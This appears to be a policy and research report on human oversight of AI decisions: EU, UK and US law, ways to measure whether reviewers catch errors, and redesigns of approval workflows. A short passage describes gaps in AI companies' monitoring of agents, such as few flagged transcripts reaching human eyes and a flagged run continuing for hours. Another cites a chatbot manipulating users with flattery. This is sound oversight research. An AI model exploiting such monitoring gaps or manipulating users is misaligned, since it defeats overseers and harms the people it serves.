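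In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA scored how likely they were to repay. When the applicant asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its clients made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not have explained the score.

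Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment as covering cases where the person who takes the final decision has full power to decide otherwise. The Court looked at the whole process of granting a loan, not only at who was formally responsible, so it was looking for what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. But the Court did not define "strongly" with a figure, and frequent agreement alone does not prove that the person depends on the system's output.

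### Five abilities

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk. Its high-risk category includes software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops such a system, to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

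- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

Much of this list overlaps with Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. The overseer gains epistemic access by being able to understand and interpret the system, and causal power by being able to override and stop it. But nothing on the list requires her to have fitting intentions, so a system can satisfy all five points even if her employer pays her by the number of approvals. The article also sets no minimum review time or detection rate.

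All five points concern what the overseer is able to do. An overseer who could override the system but never looks at its output can still meet the fourth. Article 14 requires an actual check only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation using such a system may act on a match only after two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

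### A delay of at least a year

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The recitals, which explain the amendments, mention no change to the wording of Article 14. However, the European Commission can now limit how the article applies to AI in some regulated products if other EU law protects people equally well.

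One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management, but still none on effective human oversight.

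Some systems may remain exempt for much longer. A high-risk system already on the market before the new date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling units of the same model. A private employer could therefore buy recruitment software in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Companies used to have to ensure sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to support its development.

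In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly provide more time. But the delay has a real effect on a job applicant whom a high-risk system rejects in the meantime.

### Who must counter automation bias?

Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know. They argue that it places the duty awkwardly, because the provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the workload, training and working environment, which also affect how much people rely on a machine, are up to the deployer.

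Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading it together with Article 14, so that deployers must also counter the bias as far as they control its causes. They call this reading plausible rather than certain.

The Act also leaves unclear what the provider must achieve. Many providers may simply display a warning that people tend to trust machines too much. Laux and Ruschemeier think this is not enough, because the article requires oversight to be effective. But a provider that tries too hard, for instance by constantly warning that the system's output may be wrong, could make people reject good recommendations. The Act does not mention this opposite bias, algorithm aversion, in which people trust an algorithm less than a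 human even when it is more accurate. Yet an applicant wrongly denied a loan is equally harmed whether the official overruled the software or followed it.

A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but a regulator would struggle to prove one. Awareness is a state of mind, which is hard to infer from a single bad decision. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 40% of bad recommendations. One miss is then weak evidence that she was biased. Five in a row would be stronger evidence, because a careful reviewer would miss that many only about 1% of the time, but someone would have to find all five. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect regulators and courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers knew about automation bias and look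 for suspiciously short intervals between their decisions.

Experts may also disagree about which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from research on hiring software. The provider treats the software as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software fails the test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who accepts the result may have deferred to the machine, or she may have reasonably concluded that a difference of one person proves nothing. EU discrimination law would not settle the matter by the provider's formula, because courts have relied more on context than on statistics.

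A weak human check can even exempt a system from Article 14. Providers may decide for themselves that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act sets no standard for that review. If reviewers defer to the software, the exemption is no longer justified, but the provider may already have claimed it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to check the safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exemption.

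A bank can comply with the AI Act and still make automated decisions under the GDPR. Even if it buys well-designed software and trains its staff about automation bias, its decisions count as automated under the SCHUFA judgment if the software's score determines the outcome.

### "Meaningful" in Britain, "appropriate" in America

Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

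Since February 2026, the same Act has generally let organisations make significant decisions without a human, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British lender therefore has less reason to stage a human approval, because it can automate openly if it provides these safeguards. But a human then looks only at the cases of people who object, and many people won't. Cigna, for instance, expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

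The US Defense Department uses a looser standard. Its Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and doesn't require manual control. A commander's judgment about where and when to use a weapon can be enough, even if nobody approves each target. The United States has repeatedly rejected "meaningful human control" as an international standard. DiNapoli thinks the country has sometimes understood "control" too narrowly, and proposes that control is generally meaningful if a human can understand and shape the system's outcomes.

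The directive also leaves out much of the software that prepares an attack, because it covers only weapon systems. At a demonstration in 2020, the US military tested one system that compiled data on possible targets, another that produced their coordinates and a third that matched the targets with weapons. None of the three was a weapon, so the directive did not apply to them. It would not cover an American equivalent of Lavender either, unless the software was part of a weapon.

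In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*), while Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). In July the Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A statute would be harder to undo than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite on its own. But a more basic problem, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, is that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

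### Forty-one policies and one assumption

All these rules assume that people can oversee software if the law gives them the right role. Green (2022) questioned this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule an algorithm, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people are often unable to do what the policies require. They follow bad advice and overrule good advice, and explanations do not reliably help them tell the difference.

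Green also criticizes such policies for making flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm by promising that an official will catch its mistakes, and when the official fails, the agency and the vendor can blame her.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under such a rule, the Polish labour ministry would have had to show, before profiling anyone, that clerks with little time could correct a wrong profile.

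The Allegheny County screeners resisted wrong scores, which shows that oversight can work better than Green's survey might suggest. Their example doesn't weaken the proposal, since a test could have revealed their skill. A stronger objection is that the justification could become a ritual, with agencies producing long documents that few people read. That risk would depend largely on whether the reviewers could refuse approval and whether they saw test results or only assurances.

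### Is there a right to a human decision?

Green judges human oversight mainly by whether it prevents harm, but others value a human decision for different reasons. DiNapoli cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who list nine roles that a human in the loop can play. Besides correcting errors, a human can give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the person it affects, or slow the process down.

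In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to judgement themselves. A human judge can imagine standing in the dock because she could one day stand there, whereas a machine could not. On this view, a defendant may be entitled to a human judge even if software would make fewer mistakes. Huq (2020) is sceptical of such an entitlement in *A Right to a Human Decision*. Human judges can also be biased and hard to understand, so Huq suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may protect people better.

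The democratic argument has force where the state punishes someone or takes away a child, but it doesn't support ritual oversight. An official who signs in a few seconds has not listened to the person affected or imagined herself in their place, so that person has not received a human decision. A right to a human decision would therefore require officials to spend more time than most of the 41 policies require.

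### Would the duty engineer's signature pass?

Most of these laws probably don't require the duty engineer's signature. Article 22 and its British counterpart concern decisions about individuals, and a routine software change isn't one. The AI Act covers components that serve a safety function in critical infrastructure, which the 2026 amendments define as preventing or reducing risks to the health and safety of people or property. According to the recitals, automation or efficiency alone does not count. A component is also covered if its failure would endanger people or property, so an agent that changes the control software of a power grid could be high-risk, while one that maintains an online shop is probably not. The shop would still be responsible under the GDPR for keeping its customers' data secure, whether or not anyone signed.

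The tests become relevant if a bank copies the arrangement for loans. Suppose an AI system recommends 200 credit decisions a day. A loan officer has 108 seconds for each and, like the engineer, stops one bad decision in nine.

| Test | Would the loan officer's signature pass? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, because the outcome depends almost entirely on the recommendation |
| AI Act, Article 14 | In part: she can override the system, but may not know how often its risk ratings are wrong |
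| AI Act, Article 26 | Doubtful: she has authority, but hardly enough support |
| UK, "meaningful human involvement" | Probably not, so the bank would owe applicants the safeguards for automated decisions |
| US, "appropriate levels of human judgment" | It covers only weapons, but a similar approval might pass if commanders had set suitable limits beforehand |
| Green's proposal, if the lender were a public agency | No, because the evidence shows that the oversight stops few bad decisions |

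The bank could improve her position under the European and British tests by giving her ten minutes per case and the applicant's full file. But only Green's proposal would explicitly require the bank to show, before using the system, that she catches bad decisions.

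## How can one tell a working check from a ritual one?

A careful reviewer and a useless one can have the same override rate, which is the share of the AI's proposals that the human rejects or changes. The rate is easy to calculate from the approval log, and a bank or software company that had to show that its reviewers catch bad decisions would probably look at it first.

### Two engineers who approve 97%

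Suppose two engineers each review the same 1,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful. The first rejects all 10 harmful changes and 20 harmless ones. The second rejects 30 harmless changes and approves all 10 harmful ones. Both reject 30 changes, so to tell them apart the company needs the share of harmful changes each engineer rejects (the detection rate) and the share of harmless changes each rejects (the false-alarm rate).

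| | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Detection rate | 10 of 10 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| False-alarm rate | 20 of 990 (2.0%) | 30 of 990 (3.0%) |

The second engineer could be rejecting changes at random. Someone who rejected 3% of changes that way would miss all 10 harmful ones about three times in four.

The override rate limits how many harmful changes a reviewer can stop. If 1% of changes are harmful and an engineer rejects only 0.2% of all changes, she stops at most a fifth of the harmful ones, even if every rejection is right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. A high override rate proves less because, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary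 Principle* (2026) points out, frequent corrections are not necessarily a sign of good oversight.

The detection rate can mislead too, because anyone can raise it by rejecting more. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, address this with signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity from her response bias. Sensitivity is how well she can tell bad outputs from good ones, and response bias is how readily she reports an error on given evidence. In the theory's standard model, every change arouses some degree of suspicion in the engineer. Harmful changes arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and she rejects whatever exceeds her threshold. Her sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

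*d′* = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The table shows an engineer with a *d′* of 1.9 who sees 198 harmless changes a day.

| How readily she rejects | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Harmless changes rejected a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctantly | 1% | 33% | 2 |
| Moderately | 5% | 60% | 10 |
| Readily | 20% | 85% | 40 |

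She is equally good at telling harmful changes from harmless ones in every row. A manager who rewards speed may push her towards the top row, and a recent accident may push her towards the bottom one. She needs more skill, better information or more time to raise *d′* itself. The formula assumes that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, which may be only roughly true.

Asking the engineer how well she is doing would not show whether her check works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

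### Planting known errors

The company knows which changes the engineer rejected, but may need months to learn which of the changes she approved were harmful. It can measure her detection rate sooner by planting errors in the changes she reviews.

Airports routinely test screeners with software that projects stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of real passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them, and records whether the screener reacts. A screener who reports a threat learns at once whether it was a projection. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real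 prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of those items, and those who did better on the projections also did better in the covert tests. But screeners detected a larger share of the projections than of the real items, so a score of 90% on the projections does not mean that a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

If the company planted errors at that airport's rate of 2.9%, the duty engineer would see about six a day. At 108 seconds each, reviewing them would take her about 11 minutes. They would also raise the share of harmful changes from 1% to about 4%, which should help her catch them, since people miss more errors when errors are rare. But her score would no longer measure how well she would do without planted errors.

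The number of plants the company needs depends on what it wants to claim. Suppose she catches 60 out of 60. If her true miss rate were 5%, she would catch all 60 only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰), so the company can say with 95% confidence that she misses fewer than about 5% of such errors. In general, if she catches all *n* plants, the company can say with the same confidence that her miss rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Claiming a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 plants. If she misses six of the 60, her true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

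Ranking reviewers takes more data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener gave scores reliable enough for a first indication, provided the images were hard enough. They recommend more when scores have consequences for screeners, as at airports that reward or penalise them. If two engineers each catch 80% of planted errors on average, their scores after 20 planted errors each will differ by 20 percentage points or more about one time in six.

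Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted threats. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) studied images that looked artificial, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. About one image in six had such a flaw. Screeners have reported spotting threats this way, and someone who looks for flaws may overlook a real bomb. But the effect was small when Riz à Porta and colleagues tested 83 screeners. They estimate that without threats that lined up oddly with other items, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Familiarity with the images may matter more. Detection rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, and they could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to know the images.

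A planted software change could give itself away by its style or by touching files that the agent rarely edits. The company could base its plants on real past incidents, have the agent write them, and retire each one after use. It should also report how hard the plants were to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They caught 29% of the ratings that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. A company could therefore raise or lower its detection rate by choosing easier or harder plants. Plants also can't measure how well reviewers catch errors that nobody at the company has thought of.

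Planting errors means deceiving staff, which is easier to defend if they know about the practice in general, as the airport's screeners did. Reviewers who suspect a test may behave differently, but if the planting never stops, they behave that way every day. The company must also make sure that approving a planted error does no damage, as Anthropic did with its planted command. In a benefits office, the false recommendation should concern an invented applicant, since a real one could lose her income. When the system tells an airport screener that the item she suspected was not a test, she may conclude that the bag is safe, a problem that also applies to software.

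Testing reviewers with planted errors requires an agreed right answer, which some decisions lack. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give the example of fairness, whose definitions cannot all be met at once. They also warn that proper experiments on oversight require expertise and money, may not carry over to other settings, and may need repeating whenever the software or staff change. Checklists are cheaper, but an item such as "there is a stop button" does not show whether anyone would press it in time. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and testing where its results are unclear. Planting errors in the ordinary queue would avoid some of the cost of testing, because the reviewers are already at work.

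AI companies do not seem to have published tests of their human reviewers that use planted failures. Apollo Research has tested the automated monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI this way. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, written for Apollo, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) say they know of no comparable test of the people behind those monitors. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50, after software has filtered and summarised them. Even a reviewer who made no mistakes would stop few problems if the software selected the wrong 50. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting flaws across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people.

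They also want companies to plant flawed proposals among the decisions reserved for humans, such as whether to deploy a model. That would test the most important approvals, but a company that makes a dozen such decisions a year would need several years to plant 60 of them, and its executives would probably recognise a fake.

### Other tests and what they miss

In a blind review, the engineer records her own judgement before she sees the agent's. The company can show her the change but hide its risk rating and test report. Her blind judgement shows what she can do unaided, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking how often she then disagrees with the agent. That judgement alone could overstate her value as a check, because she may drop a correct answer once she sees the agent's, as happened in the heart-sound experiment. The company should therefore compare her first answer with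 her final one.

The company can also randomly vary which option the agent recommends, as in the trial with 50 analysts. This measures how much the recommendation influences people's decisions, not whether those decisions are wrong. It is acceptable only where the company would be content with either option, which rules out decisions such as whether to recommend taking a child into care.

Review times can expose a ritual but not rule one out. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but an engineer who keeps a change open for ten minutes may not be reading it. A drop in review time is ambiguous too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts and knows how often they are wrong. If it takes her five minutes on average to find an error, she should check for about 12 minutes less when the AI becomes ten times as reliable, as long as checking is still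 worthwhile. A worker who wrongly believes the AI has improved this much saves the same 12 minutes, but the extra errors take so long to fix that she loses 33.5 minutes overall. A log of review times can't distinguish the two workers. Lijo tested the prediction only on an AI reviewer, which did check less and miss more when told the drafts were better than they were.

The time between noticing a problem and stopping it is also worth recording. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

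Companies that audit only rejections will never find the harmful changes their engineers approved. Auditing a random sample of approvals can find them, including kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, but the sample must be large. If 1% of changes are harmful and the engineer stops half of them, an audit of 60 approvals will find nothing 74% of the time. If she stops none, it will find nothing 55% of the time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a supplement that takes less work: recording how serious each defect in AI-generated work was, when someone found it, and what kind of human review it had passed. These records come late, though, and omit defects nobody has found.

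Finally, someone could ask the engineer to explain why she signed. If she can't, she probably did not understand the change. But any explanation she gives may repeat the agent's reasons, as most of the analysts' explanations did.

### Comprehension audits

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues published a stricter version of that question for AI companies. In a comprehension audit, independent experts examine whether the people responsible for a piece of AI-produced research understand it. The piece might be a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and hundreds of agents may have worked on it.

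The auditors choose some pieces of work at random and others because of warning signs, such as very little human review. They study the code and records before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The meeting lasts about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. They must say if they learned something only after approving the work.

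At least one person on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process, and good familiarity with the results. It does not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap in its understanding, and a unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. Managers may not hold a result against individual researchers.

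The audits are meant to detect when a company is losing its understanding of its own research, not to find every misunderstood experiment. If teams would fail a quarter of audits, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If they would fail only 5%, it takes 45 audits for a 90% chance. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the auditors' training and access. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit, which is reasonable for a major training decision but far too much for one of the duty engineer's 200 daily changes.

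No company has tried the method, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading criteria immature. If a pilot found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the researchers understood everything or the audit was too weak to detect any.

Code review in public AI projects offers indirect evidence of a problem. Among changes without detected AI use, the share reviewed by another person stayed at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for those changes and to 36% for AI-assisted changes. Reviewers may therefore have paid less attention while still completing the recorded step. However, regular contributors also submitted nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may be writing as many comments as before, spread over more lines.

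A team that passes an audit of understanding may still be a poor check, because an engineer can understand a system's design perfectly and overlook one malicious line. The audit therefore can't replace tests with planted errors, but it can cover work for which nobody knows the right answer in advance.

### From conditions to outcomes

The framework for effective oversight by Gaube and colleagues is broader, but it leaves open how to evaluate whether oversight works. Several of the tests above could fill that gap. The framework gives organisations a template for recording who monitors a system, what they see and how they can intervene, and it lists five conditions for monitoring and intervention. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed that two overseers might each leave the responsibility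 to the other.

| Condition in the framework | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| The overseer has the right information | Audit of what her screen showed for each decision |
| She notices the relevant signs | Planted errors |
| She interprets them correctly | Comprehension audit or blind review |
| She is able and willing to act | Share of recognised errors that she actually rejects |
| The intervention is available and works | Time from warning to halt, and whether rejected changes stay rejected |

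Gaube and colleagues set a harder standard for the whole arrangement by requiring that oversight make harm less likely and less severe. An engineer could score well on every measure in the table and still not meet this standard, for example if an automatic rollback would have undone the same harmful changes anyway.

To find out, the company could let a random half of its low-risk changes skip her signature and compare how much damage each group does. If 1% of the changes are harmful and she stops half of those, the company would need about 9,300 changes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly three months at 150 a day. The comparison works only if the company can detect the harm in both groups, and skipping her signature would be irresponsible for changes that could do serious damage.

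## Which changes make the human check work, and when is it better to drop it?

Suppose such tests show that the duty engineer stops about one harmful change in nine. The company can repair her check or stop asking for it. To repair it, the company has to take some of the other functions away from the agent. Telling her to be more careful won't achieve much, because she would still have 108 seconds per change and only the agent's account of its own work to judge it by.

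| Function | Possible change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing options | People state the goal and the limits first, or a second source proposes | Someone has to know the subject well |
| Assessing risks | People sort changes by possible damage, using past incidents | Someone has to keep the sorting up to date |
| Recommending | The agent sets out the evidence for each option without picking one | Slower decisions |
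| Confirming safety | Another team writes the tests | Duplicate work |
| Approving | The engineer gets fewer decisions, more time for each and real power to refuse | Delay |

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies and argue that no single one is enough. Researchers have tested only some of them, with mixed results.

### Options and recommendations

The engineer who wanted 50 servers upgraded and was offered 80 could have written down "50 by tomorrow" before the agent proposed anything. This takes a minute or two and lets her judge the proposal against her own goal. She can't do it 200 times a day, so it suits decisions that cover many changes, such as the week's upgrade plan. A second proposal, from a person or an AI with different leanings, also gives her something to compare with the first.

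The agent could also argue for each option and leave the choice to her. Benk and Miller (2026) tested something close to this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in each set of 16 words. Some received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, while others got only tools for exploring the evidence and its uncertainty.

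Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received a recommendation needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, while those who explored the evidence kept about the same standard as people without AI. In signal detection terms, the recommendation shifted people's threshold but barely changed their sensitivity. People who knew more about the task performed better, but the recommendation shifted their thresholds no less.

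Participants took 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored the evidence, compared with 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation. If the duty engineer's careful checks grew longer in the same proportion, she would manage 21 a day instead of 36. The experiment used word puzzles, which are very different from software changes, but it suggests that withholding the recommendation protects a reviewer's independence without necessarily making her more accurate.

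### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a decision so that the reviewer has to think about it before she can accept the AI's answer. Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and pauses this way. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Participants saw pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion with an explanation straight away. The forcing designs made participants either answer before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it.

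| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but people without AI still did much better on those cases. Accuracy across all cases hardly changed, which implies that people with forcing followed the AI's correct suggestions slightly less often. They also found the system more complex.

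Later experiments have been less encouraging. In the heart-sound trial, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answers gave up correct answers after seeing its wrong ones. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that an AI had produced for writing tasks. Some of these plans and drafts contained deliberate errors. Some participants first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. Neither exercise, alone or combined with the other, significantly reduced the acceptance of faulty work compared with no exercise.

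The question about assumptions did best in the raw figures, but after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, it was associated with less accurate feedback than no question. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although those who got it accepted the most errors.

In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made choices, such as which hotel to book, while talking to a chatbot that used manipulative techniques like flattery. Without help, they followed its steering 72% of the time. A well-timed warning that they could dismiss cut this to 54%. When they also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63%, not significantly different from either of the others. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment on mental health emergencies in which forcing people to think failed to counter a biased AI. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people assign to language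 models, mentions findings that such forcing can worsen automation bias.

The plain warning may have done better because it gave people new information, whereas forcing makes them think harder about what they already have. An engineer who sees only the agent's summary won't find the missing database test by thinking about it longer. Forcing may still be worth trying on a few important decisions where she has her own evidence, provided the company measures whether she then catches more errors.

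### Three fixed decision points

An experiment that changed several things at once produced a much larger improvement. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tested HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a system in which AI agents carry out a social science study from the question to the manuscript. The system stops three times for a human, who chooses the research question, later approves or rejects the method for telling cause from coincidence, and finally decides whether to publish. The human makes the first two decisions before seeing the final results, so an attractive result can't influence those decisions.

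The main experiment compared 100 runs of HLER with 100 runs of a version without the human decisions, on four datasets and with the same AI model. Three experts judged the output without knowing which version had produced it. They found at least one critical failure, such as an invented reference or a conclusion that the data did not support, in 72% of runs without the human decisions and 16% of runs with them. The gap was widest for historical population registers from China, which were probably rare in the model's training data.

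The human decisions don't account for all of HLER's advantage, because HLER also processed its data with fixed code, whereas the other version used code that the AI wrote for the occasion. Another 80 runs varied the two features separately, with 20 runs for each combination.

| Share of runs with a critical failure | Human decisions | No human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

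Removing the fixed code did more damage than removing the humans. With the fixed code in place, the human decisions prevented three failures in 20 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 16% failure rate also depends on what counted as a failure. A run counted as a success if the human refused to publish a flawed study, so a person who refused everything would have had a perfect score. In 35 of HLER's 100 runs, the method could not support a causal claim, yet only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 runs must therefore have been flawed studies that did not count as failures, presumably because a human stopped them. That is a real achievement. But the other 84 runs did not all produce sound research, and the results don't show how many sound studies the humans refused.

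The experiment also cannot show whether early decisions work better than a single review at the end, because no version had only a final review. The AI agents that helped with the approvals ran only in the version with human decisions. The researchers did not record how long the humans spent or what they looked at. The results support the package as a whole and give some reason to think that a few well-placed decisions can be useful.

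### The duty engineer's new day

In HLER, a person makes three decisions per study, while the duty engineer makes 200 a day. Mitchell and colleagues suggest reducing loads like the engineer's by specifying what an agent may do without approval, and by letting it finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it. They also suggest enforced breaks and rotation between tasks.

At the moment, 1.6 harmful changes a day reach the engineer. At an average of €10,000 each, they would cost the company €16,000 a day if nobody stopped them. Suppose senior engineers study past incidents and find that 150 of the daily changes are of types that are easy to reverse. On average, 0.6 of these are harmful each day, and each harmful change costs only €500. The other 50 affect customer data, payments or access rights. One of these is harmful each day, and it costs €15,700.

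The company now lets the agent release the 150 routine changes without a signature. Each goes first to 1% of the servers, and software reverses it if errors rise. The agent submits the other 50 in 20 groups of related changes, so the engineer works out the background only once per group. She spends 15 minutes on each group, or five hours in total. In the sixth hour she reviews two extra groups that contain planted errors and three routine changes that a computer picks at random. She doesn't know which groups contain the planted errors.

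| | Signing everything | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that need a signature | 200 | 50, in 20 groups |
| Review time | 10 minutes for 36 changes, none for 164 | 15 minutes per group |
| Harmful changes the engineer stops | One every six days | Three every five days |
| Share of harmful changes stopped | 11% | 38% |
| Expected loss per day | €14,300 | €6,600 |

The table assumes that she still catches 60% of the harmful changes she examines. Most of the gain comes from examining the consequential changes. If she kept her old method but used all 36 careful checks on the 50 consequential changes, she would prevent about €6,800 of losses a day instead of €1,700. Grouping raises this to €9,400, but a harmful change may be harder to spot among several harmless ones. If her detection rate fell to 30%, she would prevent only €4,700, less than without grouping, and the company should abandon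 the groups.

Sorting has its own risk, because nobody reads a dangerous change that is misclassified as routine. The three random checks a day can reveal such a mistake even if the change turns out to be harmless. Staged release helps with damage that shows up immediately, like the crashes after CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, but does little about a security hole that nobody notices for months.

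### Reviewers nobody has to trust

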